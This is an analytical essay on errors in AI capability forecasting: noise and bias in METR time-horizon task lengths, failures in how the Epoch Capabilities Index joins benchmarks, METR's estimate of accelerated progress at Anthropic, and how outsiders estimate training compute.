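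Errors at the old suite's limit can still affect a curve that joins the two suites. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Astra was available by early September, about seven months later. Going from 12 to 40 hours in that time implies a doubling time of 4.0 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 7.2 hours, as the private tasks alone suggest, the doubling time is 2.8 months. Anyone who joins the suites should give little weight to the last few TH1.1 points, or re-measure those models on TH2, where they should fall well inside the range.

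Kinniment and colleagues accompany the new results with robustness checks and diagnostics of the time-horizon fits, where an important thing to look for is how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before TH2 appeared, warned that the roughly straight-line relationship between length and difficulty found so far might not hold for longer tasks, and that checks which assume a straight line would not reveal the change. If difficulty rose more slowly with length between 30 and 100 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon. If it rose faster, horizons would seem to stall.

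TH2 will also saturate. At 3.6 months per doubling, making the suite's longest tasks four times as long delays saturation by only about seven months. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which adds up to 160 hours of skilled work for a 40-hour task. Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to estimate the lengths of the longest tasks instead of measuring them, which makes the slope depend more on the accuracy of those estimates.

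## Check the errors in the difficulty scale

Errors in the tasks' human completion times carry over into the time horizons. The strongest models' horizons depend mainly on the longest tasks, and the completion times for most of those tasks are estimates.

### How a task gets its length

A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and the other in 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts for the original suite, totaling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded, so the usual four attempts per task gave about two usable times on average.

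If nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have lengths estimated this way. The share is 84% for tasks of eight hours or more (26 of 31), compared with 20% for shorter tasks (about 40 of 197).

METR measured the noise in both timed and estimated task lengths. For timings, it compared successful times on the same task. For estimates, it used tasks that people completed after a researcher had estimated the length. About 80% of single timings are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging timings reduces the noise. By METR's figures, the geometric mean of two timings should be within a factor of about 2 in 80% of cases, and the geometric mean of four within about 1.6. The figure for estimates may be too optimistic for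 the longest tasks, because METR could check estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished.

### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

Random errors don't cancel out at the extremes of a catalogue. In most sky surveys, faint objects far outnumber bright ones, so noise makes more faint objects look bright than the reverse, as *Deep observations of the Super-CLASS super-cluster at 325 MHz with the GMRT* (2016) explains. Many objects recorded just above a brightness limit therefore belong below it. Astronomers call this Eddington bias, after Arthur Eddington, who described it in 1913.

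The bias is usually smaller for objects well above the detection limit, because noise of a fixed size matters less for brighter objects. *The European Large Area ISO Survey VIII* reports that the bias in an infrared survey was less than 34% for objects above one brightness level and less than 13% for those above a level 1.4 times as high. Proportional errors don't matter less for brighter objects. *Interplanetary Scintillation studies with the Murchison Wide-field Array III* (2018) describes a radio survey in which changes in the solar wind caused the same percentage error for strong and weak sources. The astronomers simulated the combined effect of this error and ordinary noise 10,000 times and used the results to correct their counts. METR's timings also have proportional errors, with no clear sign that the percentage depends on the task's length.

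Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that take 4 hours and 10 that take 16, and researchers estimate all the lengths. If 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4, about one in ten is more than 4 times too long. Ten of the 4-hour tasks would then be listed at more than 16 hours, along with five of the 16-hour tasks, so two thirds of the tasks listed at more than 16 hours would actually take 4. Only one 16-hour task would be listed at less than 4 hours. If researchers timed each task once instead of estimating its length, about four of the 4-hour tasks would be listed at more than 16 hours, and with four successful timings per task, practically none would.

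METR therefore thinks that the lengths of most of its longest tasks are probably overestimated. Estimates could avoid this bias if researchers who were unsure about a task chose a figure closer to what similar tasks usually take. Tasks with both an estimate and a measured time can be used to check for the bias. If the measured times rise in proportion to the estimates, the long estimates are right on average, but if they rise more slowly, the long estimates are too high. Astronomers working with the Euclid space telescope found the same bias by a similar comparison. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Multi-band photometry validation on COSMOS extragalactic sources* (2026) reports that the faintest detected objects looked brighter than expected.

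### Estimating a horizon without the noise

Noise in the task lengths affects models differently. A mid-range model's horizon has many tasks on both sides, so overestimated and underestimated lengths roughly cancel out. The strongest model's horizon lies near the end of the suite, where most errors are in the same direction. If it solves tasks listed at 16 hours that really take 8, its 50% horizon comes out too long. The 80% horizon tends to come out too short for all models, because it is more sensitive to hard tasks whose lengths are underestimated.

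METR can't remove the noise from its data, but it can add more and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Estimate the existing noise. METR used a standard deviation of 1.05 in the natural logarithm of an estimated length, and 0.78/√n for the geometric mean of n timings.
2. Multiply the task lengths by random factors, so that the added noise has λ times the variance of the existing noise. METR made 200 such datasets for each value of λ and left the very short tasks unchanged.
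3. Fit the model's horizon to each dataset.
4. Fit the formula (horizon with added noise)/(observed horizon) = exp(rλ), which gives r.
5. Set λ to −1, which stands for no noise at all. The corrected horizon is the observed one times exp(−r).

For Opus 4.6, the standard fit gave a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours, a drop of 36%. This corresponds to an r of about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise would lengthen the horizon by 57% on average. METR repeated the correction with other curves, including a Weibull curve, a shape from survival analysis, and with the private tasks alone:

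| Fit for Opus 4.6 | Corrected horizon, all tasks | Change | Corrected horizon, private tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min | −26% |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min | −3% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min | −30% |

The two logistic fits disagreed by more than three hours before the correction and by 13 minutes after it. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from noise in the task lengths, which affects the standard fit more. The standard fit on the private tasks gives a horizon right at the lower end of METR's published interval.

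The correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase. Reversing these effects reduces the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 60%. SIMEX also extrapolates from noisier data to noise-free data, and no real noise-free data exist to check the result.

METR also tried a simpler test that capped every task's length at eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, and older models' by less. The cap also shortens correct lengths, and it misses errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six hours. But some horizons stayed above eight hours, so those horizons can't be mainly due to a few long tasks with wildly overestimated lengths.

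For the trend, what matters most is that noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it lowers the end of the curve and leaves the rest almost unchanged. A rough calculation from TH1.1 horizons shows the effect over a long and a short period:

| Period | Doubling time as published | With Opus 4.6 lowered by 36% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 138 days | 151 days |
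| GPT-5 (August 2025) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 104 days | 166 days |

Progress over the last six months seems to speed up without the correction and slow slightly with it. Neither conclusion is safe, because a slope between two points is a crude measure and the interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider than the correction. The fast growth later reported with TH2 also makes a real slowdown unlikely. The noise barely affects the three-year trend, but over six months it is large enough to create or hide an acceleration.

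### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in ability

Even a perfectly measured length may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their refit of TH1.1, which covered 26 AI models. Their Model 1 has the form

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is a slope shared by all AI models. The function f, also shared by all AI models, converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can have any smooth shape as long as it never falls. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes METR's logistic curve with a common slope, which is the baseline for comparison.

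Their Model 2 uses item response theory, which estimates abilities and difficulties together. Each task gets its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts, and tasks from the same family can be harder or easier as a group.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Suppose f rises only a fifth as steeply there as elsewhere, and an AI model's ability improves steadily at a rate that normally doubles its horizon every 7 months. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings, which would normally take 27 months. With the flat stretch it takes five and a half months, so the horizon seems to double every 6 weeks although ability is improving no faster than before.

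A more flexible curve always fits the data it was made from at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, using four scoring rules, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models beat the baseline on all 12. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

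In Model 2, an AI model plotted at 4 minutes and one plotted at 15 minutes have similar chances of success on tasks of every length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A jump within this range is therefore weak evidence of progress, even though the full step from 4 to 15 minutes looks like almost two doublings on the curve.

The flat part of the scale may also explain some of the disagreement between TH1 and TH1.1. Nearly all of the stretch between the two scales came from two versions of GPT-4, with horizons between 3.5 and 8.5 minutes. Where tasks of very different lengths are about equally hard, a small change in the tasks can change a model's horizon a lot. A trend line that starts with GPT-4 in 2023 therefore starts where horizons are poorly determined.

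None of this overturns METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted ability (α) instead of time horizon, the points fell almost exactly on METR's (R² = 0.996). METR fits a straight line to results on tasks of all lengths, so the flat stretch has little influence on the fit. Its horizons may in effect measure ability, converted slightly inaccurately into minutes. The close match supports the shape of METR's curve but not its doubling time, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale of the ability axis to fit METR's points.

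### Errors that shift the curve and errors that bend it

Errors in the task lengths affect the trend in the same way as the change of scale from TH1 to TH1.1. Suppose the recorded length of a task is c × (true length)^(1 + γ), where c is an error factor that is the same for every task and γ represents an error that grows or shrinks with length. Then the measured growth rate is the true rate multiplied by 1 + γ, and c only shifts the level of the curve.

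The choice of whom to time can cause a large constant error. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the ratio were the same for every task, using maintainers' times would shorten all horizons by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At 7 months per doubling, the shorter horizons would delay every forecast date by 16 to 29 months, but the doubling time would stay the same.

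In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how closely real errors in the human times behave like constant ones. METR treats these times as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler included their uncertainty when estimating the horizons and doubling times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after eight hours would have needed longer than that. Yet doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, even when a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

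This result is compatible with METR's SIMEX correction, which lengthened the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 by 9% in the calculation above. It is reassuring about a trend over several years, but it doesn't rule out a large error over six months. The two corrections to the level of Opus 4.6's horizon partly cancel. Reducing it by 36% for noise and then increasing it by 28–47% for failed attempts leaves it only 6–18% below the published figure. This estimate roughly combines two separate analyses.

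Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with human estimates of difficulty, and found an even shorter doubling time than on METR's own tasks. They suspected an error that varies with difficulty. The estimates may have been too low for the easier problems, which would make weak models' horizons too short and the curve too steep.

The one such error that ErnestScribbler could not test would flatten METR's curve instead. Harder tasks may have had stronger human testers, because METR assigned them or because only the strongest finished. The second possibility resembles Malmquist bias, in which a survey detects only the most luminous distant objects. The recorded times for long tasks would then be shorter than the people who did the short tasks would have needed, and the strongest AI models' horizons would be too short as well.

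One-minute and 16-hour tasks are 9.9 doublings apart. If the testers on the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on the one-minute tasks, equally fast testers would put the two 10.9 doublings apart, and horizons would grow 10% faster than the published curve shows. Applied to the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and assuming that the testers' advantage grows evenly with the logarithm of task length, the effect would be:

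| Speed advantage of testers on 16-hour tasks | Doubling time with equally fast testers |
|---|---|
| None | 131 days |
| 2 times | 119 days |
| 5 times | 106 days |
| 18 times | 92 days |

The last two rows use the gap between contractors and maintainers and are probably extreme, because METR's testers generally don't know the tasks beforehand. A twofold advantage is more plausible, and its effect is about as large as the noise correction's over three years, but in the opposite direction.

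ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. If the data show who attempted each task, and enough people attempted both short and long tasks, an analyst could estimate each person's speed and each task's length together. Otherwise, METR could ask a few people to do a sample of tasks from across the scale. Neither method helps with the 26 long tasks that have only estimated lengths. The error in those estimates depends on how skilled a person the researcher had in mind. A written definition of that person would at least keep the standard the same for short and long tasks.

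## Test the joins when several benchmarks form one scale

No single benchmark can measure both the earliest and the latest models. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both have scored zero on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. A curve that covers many years therefore has to join several benchmarks, and an error in one join can distort every later part of the curve.

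Astronomers measure large distances in a similar way. They calculate the distances of nearby stars from how much the stars appear to shift as the Earth orbits the Sun. Some of these stars pulsate at a rate that reveals their true brightness, so astronomers can use similar stars to find the distances of nearby galaxies. They then use those galaxies to calibrate a type of supernova that is visible much farther away. Each step of this distance ladder depends on objects that astronomers can measure with two methods. If the distances to the pulsating stars are 5% too large, the supernova distances will also be 5% too large. On an AI scale, the models tested on two benchmarks connect one step to the next.

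### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho, Denain and colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The method resembles item response theory, which can put people who took different versions of an exam on one scale. In a common form of the theory, the chance that person i answers question j correctly is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where θᵢ is the person's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. The fit estimates all three together from the table of right and wrong answers.

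Ho and colleagues put whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of ability.

Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the equation's predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 and measured everything else relative to it.

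The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. It did not use release dates. Among record-setting models, ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When the team allowed the trend to bend once, its slope increased in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95.

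Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect an acceleration in simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. That rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose one period in five contains an acceleration and the method detects every one. At the 38% rate, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones in 100 periods. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which need other evidence to confirm them.

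The simulated benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. The experiment therefore shows how often noise looks like an acceleration, but gives little evidence about what happens when the set of benchmarks changes abruptly.

### A join between two benchmarks

Suppose models X, Y and Z came out a year apart. X and Y have scores on both an old and a new benchmark, while Z has a score only on the new one. The old benchmark anchors the scale, with its difficulty fixed at 0 and its slope at 1.

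| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Y | 90% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Z | – | 90% | 4.4 |

A model's ability is the log-odds of its score, divided by the benchmark's slope, plus the benchmark's difficulty. On the old benchmark, X has odds of 1 to 1 and Y has odds of 9 to 1, so their abilities are 0 and ln 9, or 2.2. X and Y are also 2.2 apart in log-odds on the new benchmark, so its slope is 1. Y scores 50% on it, so its difficulty equals Y's ability, 2.2. Z has odds of 9 to 1 on the new benchmark, so its ability is 2.2 above that difficulty, or 4.4. Progress is steady at 2.2 units a year.

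Now suppose Y took the new benchmark in a poor scaffold and scored 30% instead of 50%. X and Y are then only 1.35 apart in log-odds on the new benchmark, so the fit gives it a slope of 0.61 and a difficulty of 3.6. Z's score is the same as before, but its estimated ability rises to 7.2. Progress seems to speed up from 2.2 units in the first year to 5.0 in the second. Differences between later models that take only the new benchmark also come out 1.6 times too large. If those models are used to calibrate a third benchmark, differences measured on it will be too large by the same factor.

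This does not show up in the fit, which has five scores and five unknowns (three abilities, and the new benchmark's difficulty and slope) and so reproduces every score exactly in both cases. A third shared model would add two scores and only one unknown, leaving one score to check the join. Ho and colleagues fit all their benchmarks at once, so other scores can reduce the effect of a single bad one if enough models link the benchmarks.

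### How joins go wrong

Shared models are scarcest on the newest benchmarks, where forecasters need them most. Few models do well on these benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates how hard the benchmarks are. The fit minimises squared errors in the scores themselves, so mistaking 1% for 2% adds almost nothing to the total error. But those scores are 0.7 apart in log-odds, which on a benchmark with a slope of 1 is 15 months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The fit may then overestimate the capability of the first models to do well on such a benchmark, which makes the latest part of the curve too steep until more scores come in.

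The number of models that two benchmarks share can also be misleading, because ten versions of one model provide much less evidence for joining the benchmarks than ten unrelated models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and notes that many were variants of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

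Two benchmarks may also measure different skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall ability, and worse on one that uses images. Adding coding tests to an index will therefore move Claude models up relative to others. The weight given to each skill can also change the measured rate of progress. If coding ability grows by 1.0 unit a year and mathematical ability by 0.4, an index that weights them equally grows by 0.7. Raising the weight of coding to three quarters increases this to 0.85, an apparent acceleration of 21%, although neither skill is improving faster.

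How serious this is depends on how closely different skills are correlated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as rankings on tests of the same capability, which supports using a single scale, at least for a rough ordering. But the models ranged from very small to very large, and over such a range rankings can agree even if the leading models have quite different strengths. The study also left out multi-turn tasks, which excludes the long agent tasks that now matter most. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed better than benchmarks of the same skill, so replacing multiple-choice tests with written answers could itself distort a scale.

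Hardy and colleagues found that general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than general ability alone (0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also found that as models get larger, their scores can rise on one benchmark and fall on another.

The equation also assumes that better models do better on a benchmark's questions. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on individual questions, using sets of six models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it flagged 48% to 58% of the questions because success did not rise steadily with model strength. The flags only mark questions for review. The result also may not hold for the best models, because none of the Qwen models used had more than 32 billion parameters.

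A join can also fail because developers train new models for the tests in current use, but the older models that link a new benchmark to the scale had no such training. In the example above, suppose Z would have scored 80% on the new benchmark without targeted training. Its ability would be 3.6 instead of 4.4, and its gain over Y would be 1.4 instead of 2.2. The training would have exaggerated that year's progress by 58%.

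Weighting is another problem. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Using results on individual questions avoids this. Epoch AI did so in its April 2026 study of acceleration, which combined several mathematics tests into one index, but many benchmarks don't publish results by question.

### What counts as an equal step

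Even with perfect joins, the size of a unit depends on an assumption about the tasks. The logistic curve in the equation corresponds to a particular spread of task difficulties. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark, its successor scores 73% a year later, and the next one scores 88% after another year. Three different assumptions about the curve give these results:

| Assumed spread of difficulties | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Second year relative to first |
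|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy, with many very easy and very hard tasks | 0.88 | 1.64 | 1.9 |

The same scores can thus show a slight slowdown, steady progress or almost a doubling of the pace. The Cauchy case is extreme. With several overlapping benchmarks, an analyst can compare how well different curves fit, but the data may not be enough to choose between them.

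This limits what a ratio of two growth rates can show. As with TH1 and TH1.1, the ratio stays the same if the whole scale is stretched evenly, but changes if one end is stretched more than the other.

### Indexes that start again with each version

Some indexes replace their contents with each new version instead of joining old and new benchmarks on one scale. Artificial Analysis, which released version 5 of its index in October 2026, does this. Readers can compare models within a version without relying on a join, because the contents stay the same, but an unchanged model can get a different score in another version.

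Suppose two models score 50 and 70 on the old version of an index and 30 and 45 on the new one, and a newer model scores 60 on the new version. Plotting the published scores as one series would show a fall from 70 to 60. A forecaster could convert the 60 to the old scale in several ways:

| Method of conversion | Newer model on old scale | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference for the previous best model (25 points) | 85 | 15 |
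| Fit a line through both shared models | 90 | 20 |
| Multiply by the previous best model's ratio (70/45) | 93 | 23 |

The largest gain is about 50% larger than the smallest, and two shared models are too few to determine which method is right. The slopes within each version are more reliable. If the publisher re-runs enough old models, a forecaster can calibrate the versions against each other, as with TH1 and TH1.1.

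A joined scale also has versions, although they are less visible. Each new fit can change the estimated abilities of old models, because new scores change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks used to test those models. A forecaster should keep a dated copy of the scale to avoid mistaking revised estimates for new progress.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before rests partly on a joined scale. METR staff worked on the assessment from August to October 2026 and reported two results that are easy to confuse. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also drew on interviews and internal data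 to reach its overall judgement, which had a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's version of the index as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect this version to Epoch AI's data, so values on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

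Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and point out where the redactions mattered.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulties gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. These results show, on real data, the same problem as the table of assumed spreads above.

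The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With models from all developers, METR got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

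By a rough calculation, a small error in the scores around October 2025 would account for the difference, because one slope ends there and the other begins, so the error changes both. The calculation assumes 19 months at the earlier pace, from March 2024 to October 2025, followed by 12 months at 1.9 times that pace. If the index placed the October 2025 models too low by 3.2 months of progress at the earlier pace, the corrected ratio is 1.4. If it placed them too high by half a month of such progress, the corrected ratio is 2.0.

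dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which makes these errors about 4 points and 0.7 points. Two unreleased models on the graph differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one model. If so, versions of a single model differ by more than the error that separates a ratio of 1.9 from one of 2.0. That is a problem for a rule with a threshold at twice the earlier pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the company's private report. No joined scale can resolve such a difference.

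The variations that Brinsa describes concern task difficulties and the choice of models. None uses a fixed set of benchmarks, so a changed mix of benchmarks could still have produced the acceleration. METR did warn that overfitting to benchmarks, or Anthropic's slow growth before late 2025, could have raised the estimate.

The best evidence against a fault in Anthropic's index comes from Epoch AI's index. The forum writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's public models show a similar break on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, with the slope roughly doubling. A peculiarity of Anthropic's internal tests could not have caused that second break, but the two indexes use the same statistical method, so they could share some errors. OpenAI's models showed a similar break in 2024, so Anthropic's may reflect the company catching up in training models to reason.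 That would be real progress but a poor basis for expecting further accelerations.

A converted score isn't a second measurement. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index but well above trend on Anthropic's. However, the Epoch AI figure apparently came from converting Anthropic's values to Epoch AI's scale, so the disagreement reflected the conversion.

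A bad join can also produce a single jump when models start to be tested mainly on new benchmarks, but so can a larger model. dprkay found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matches METR's graph quite well. Forecasters should try fitting a curve with a jump as well as one with only a change of slope, because a jump raises the level only once.

### Checks on the joins

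**Leave out one benchmark at a time.** Refit the scale without each benchmark in turn and record the slope, or the ratio of slopes if the claim is about acceleration. Small changes can add up. Suppose that leaving out any one of Epoch AI's 38 benchmarks changed the slope of 0.55 by just 0.01. The standard formula for combining such changes, called the jackknife, is

standard error = √[((n − 1)/n) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

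where n is the number of benchmarks, sᵢ is the slope without benchmark i, and s̄ is the average of these slopes. With half of the changes upwards and half downwards, the result is 0.06, about as large as the uncertainty in the published interval. The formula treats the benchmarks as a random sample of possible tests, which they are not, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether its conclusions held when it dropped single observations or short blocks of time. This method detects one odd model but can miss a faulty benchmark that affects many models. Dropping one benchmark at a time reveals little when an index has hundreds, so the analyst should drop whole groups, such as all coding tests, all internal tests, or all tests added after the suspected acceleration.

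A suspected acceleration can be tested by refitting the curve on a fixed set of benchmarks, using only those on which models from both before and after the change were tested. If the acceleration persists, the addition of new benchmarks did not cause it. A fixed set covers only a few years before it saturates, so a longer curve needs several sets that overlap in time. Where the sets overlap, their slopes should agree within their errors.

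Researchers can test a join by **predicting held-out scores**. They hide some models' scores on the new benchmark, estimate those models' abilities from their old benchmark scores, and compare the predicted scores with the real ones. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose a fourth model scored 75% on the old benchmark. The correct join predicts that it will score 25% on the new one, and the faulty join predicts 18%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 4 points, so one model's score isn't enough to tell the two joins apart reliably, but scores from several models could be.

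The analyst should also plot the prediction errors against release dates. If newer models consistently score higher than predicted on the new benchmark, developers may have trained for it, or it may measure a skill that is improving faster than the others, and either would bend the curve.

Desai and colleagues applied a version of this check to individual questions. They hid 20% of the results from a pair of benchmarks and predicted them twice, once with one shared ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict no better, the pair can share a scale. They chose the hidden results at random from all models, but a forecaster who wants to extend a trend should hide the newest models' results instead.

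Ho and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can run the first two checks on the public index. Only the company itself, or an evaluator with the same access as METR, can run them on Anthropic's version. The results would be a short list of ratios, which Anthropic could publish without naming a benchmark or revealing how it trains its models.

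## Audit what is counted in compute trends

Many of the recent points on a training compute curve are outsiders' estimates, because developers of leading models rarely publish how much compute they used. The curve also depends on which operations and which models are counted. Unlike ability, though, compute can be plotted without tests that saturate or benchmarks that have to be joined.

### Estimating compute from outside

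Many published compute trends come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. When a developer doesn't report a model's training compute, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to work it out. The preferred one counts operations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

For a language model, each token is an example, and an epoch is one pass through the data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process a token, and four more to calculate how the parameters should change. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

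The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves, typically 30–50% for large runs. OpenAI, for example, reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilization of 30%:

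2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A utilization of 50% would give 1.35 × 10²². Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% range. If only the utilization is uncertain, an estimate is graded "confident", meaning within a factor of 3, which here is 2.7 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²². But the 16-bit format was also a guess. In another of Epoch AI's examples, not knowing the format could change the result by a factor of 4. That can lower an estimate's grade to "likely", meaning within a factor of 10. The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative", meaning within a factor of 31, because it relies on secondhand reports. If compute grows fivefold a year, these factors correspond to about 8, 17 and 26 months of growth.

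Even the operations formula isn't exact. Epoch AI added up the operations in the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Applying the formula to all 213 million parameters gives a total more than a third higher. Some of those parameters are in lookup tables for words, which need no arithmetic.

When both kinds of information are missing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against compute for reference models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. This works only if the new model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the reference models. A model trained with better methods will seem to have used more compute than it did, so an old reference set leads to overestimates for new models. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI limited the reference set to models at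 least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also warns against using such estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute.

### Which operations count

Developers pretrain a language model on large amounts of text, then often use reinforcement learning, which trains it on the results of its attempts at tasks. Epoch AI's main compute figure covers pretraining, including that of any base model used as a component, and fine-tuning has a separate column. DataHub (2026), which mirrors the data, also lists a separate field for post-training compute. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 50% of the total in two years, total compute grows 5.6-fold a year, but a curve of pretraining alone still shows fourfold growth.

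Synthetic data and distillation raise a similar problem, because another model uses compute to generate the training text. Epoch AI's estimation rules don't cover this compute. A teacher model performs about two operations per parameter to generate a token, and the student performs six per parameter to train on it. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters and the student reads each token once, the teacher performs 20 operations for every 6 of the student's. Counting both would multiply the student's training compute by 4.3. A curve that leaves out the teachers' compute will rise too slowly as distillation spreads.

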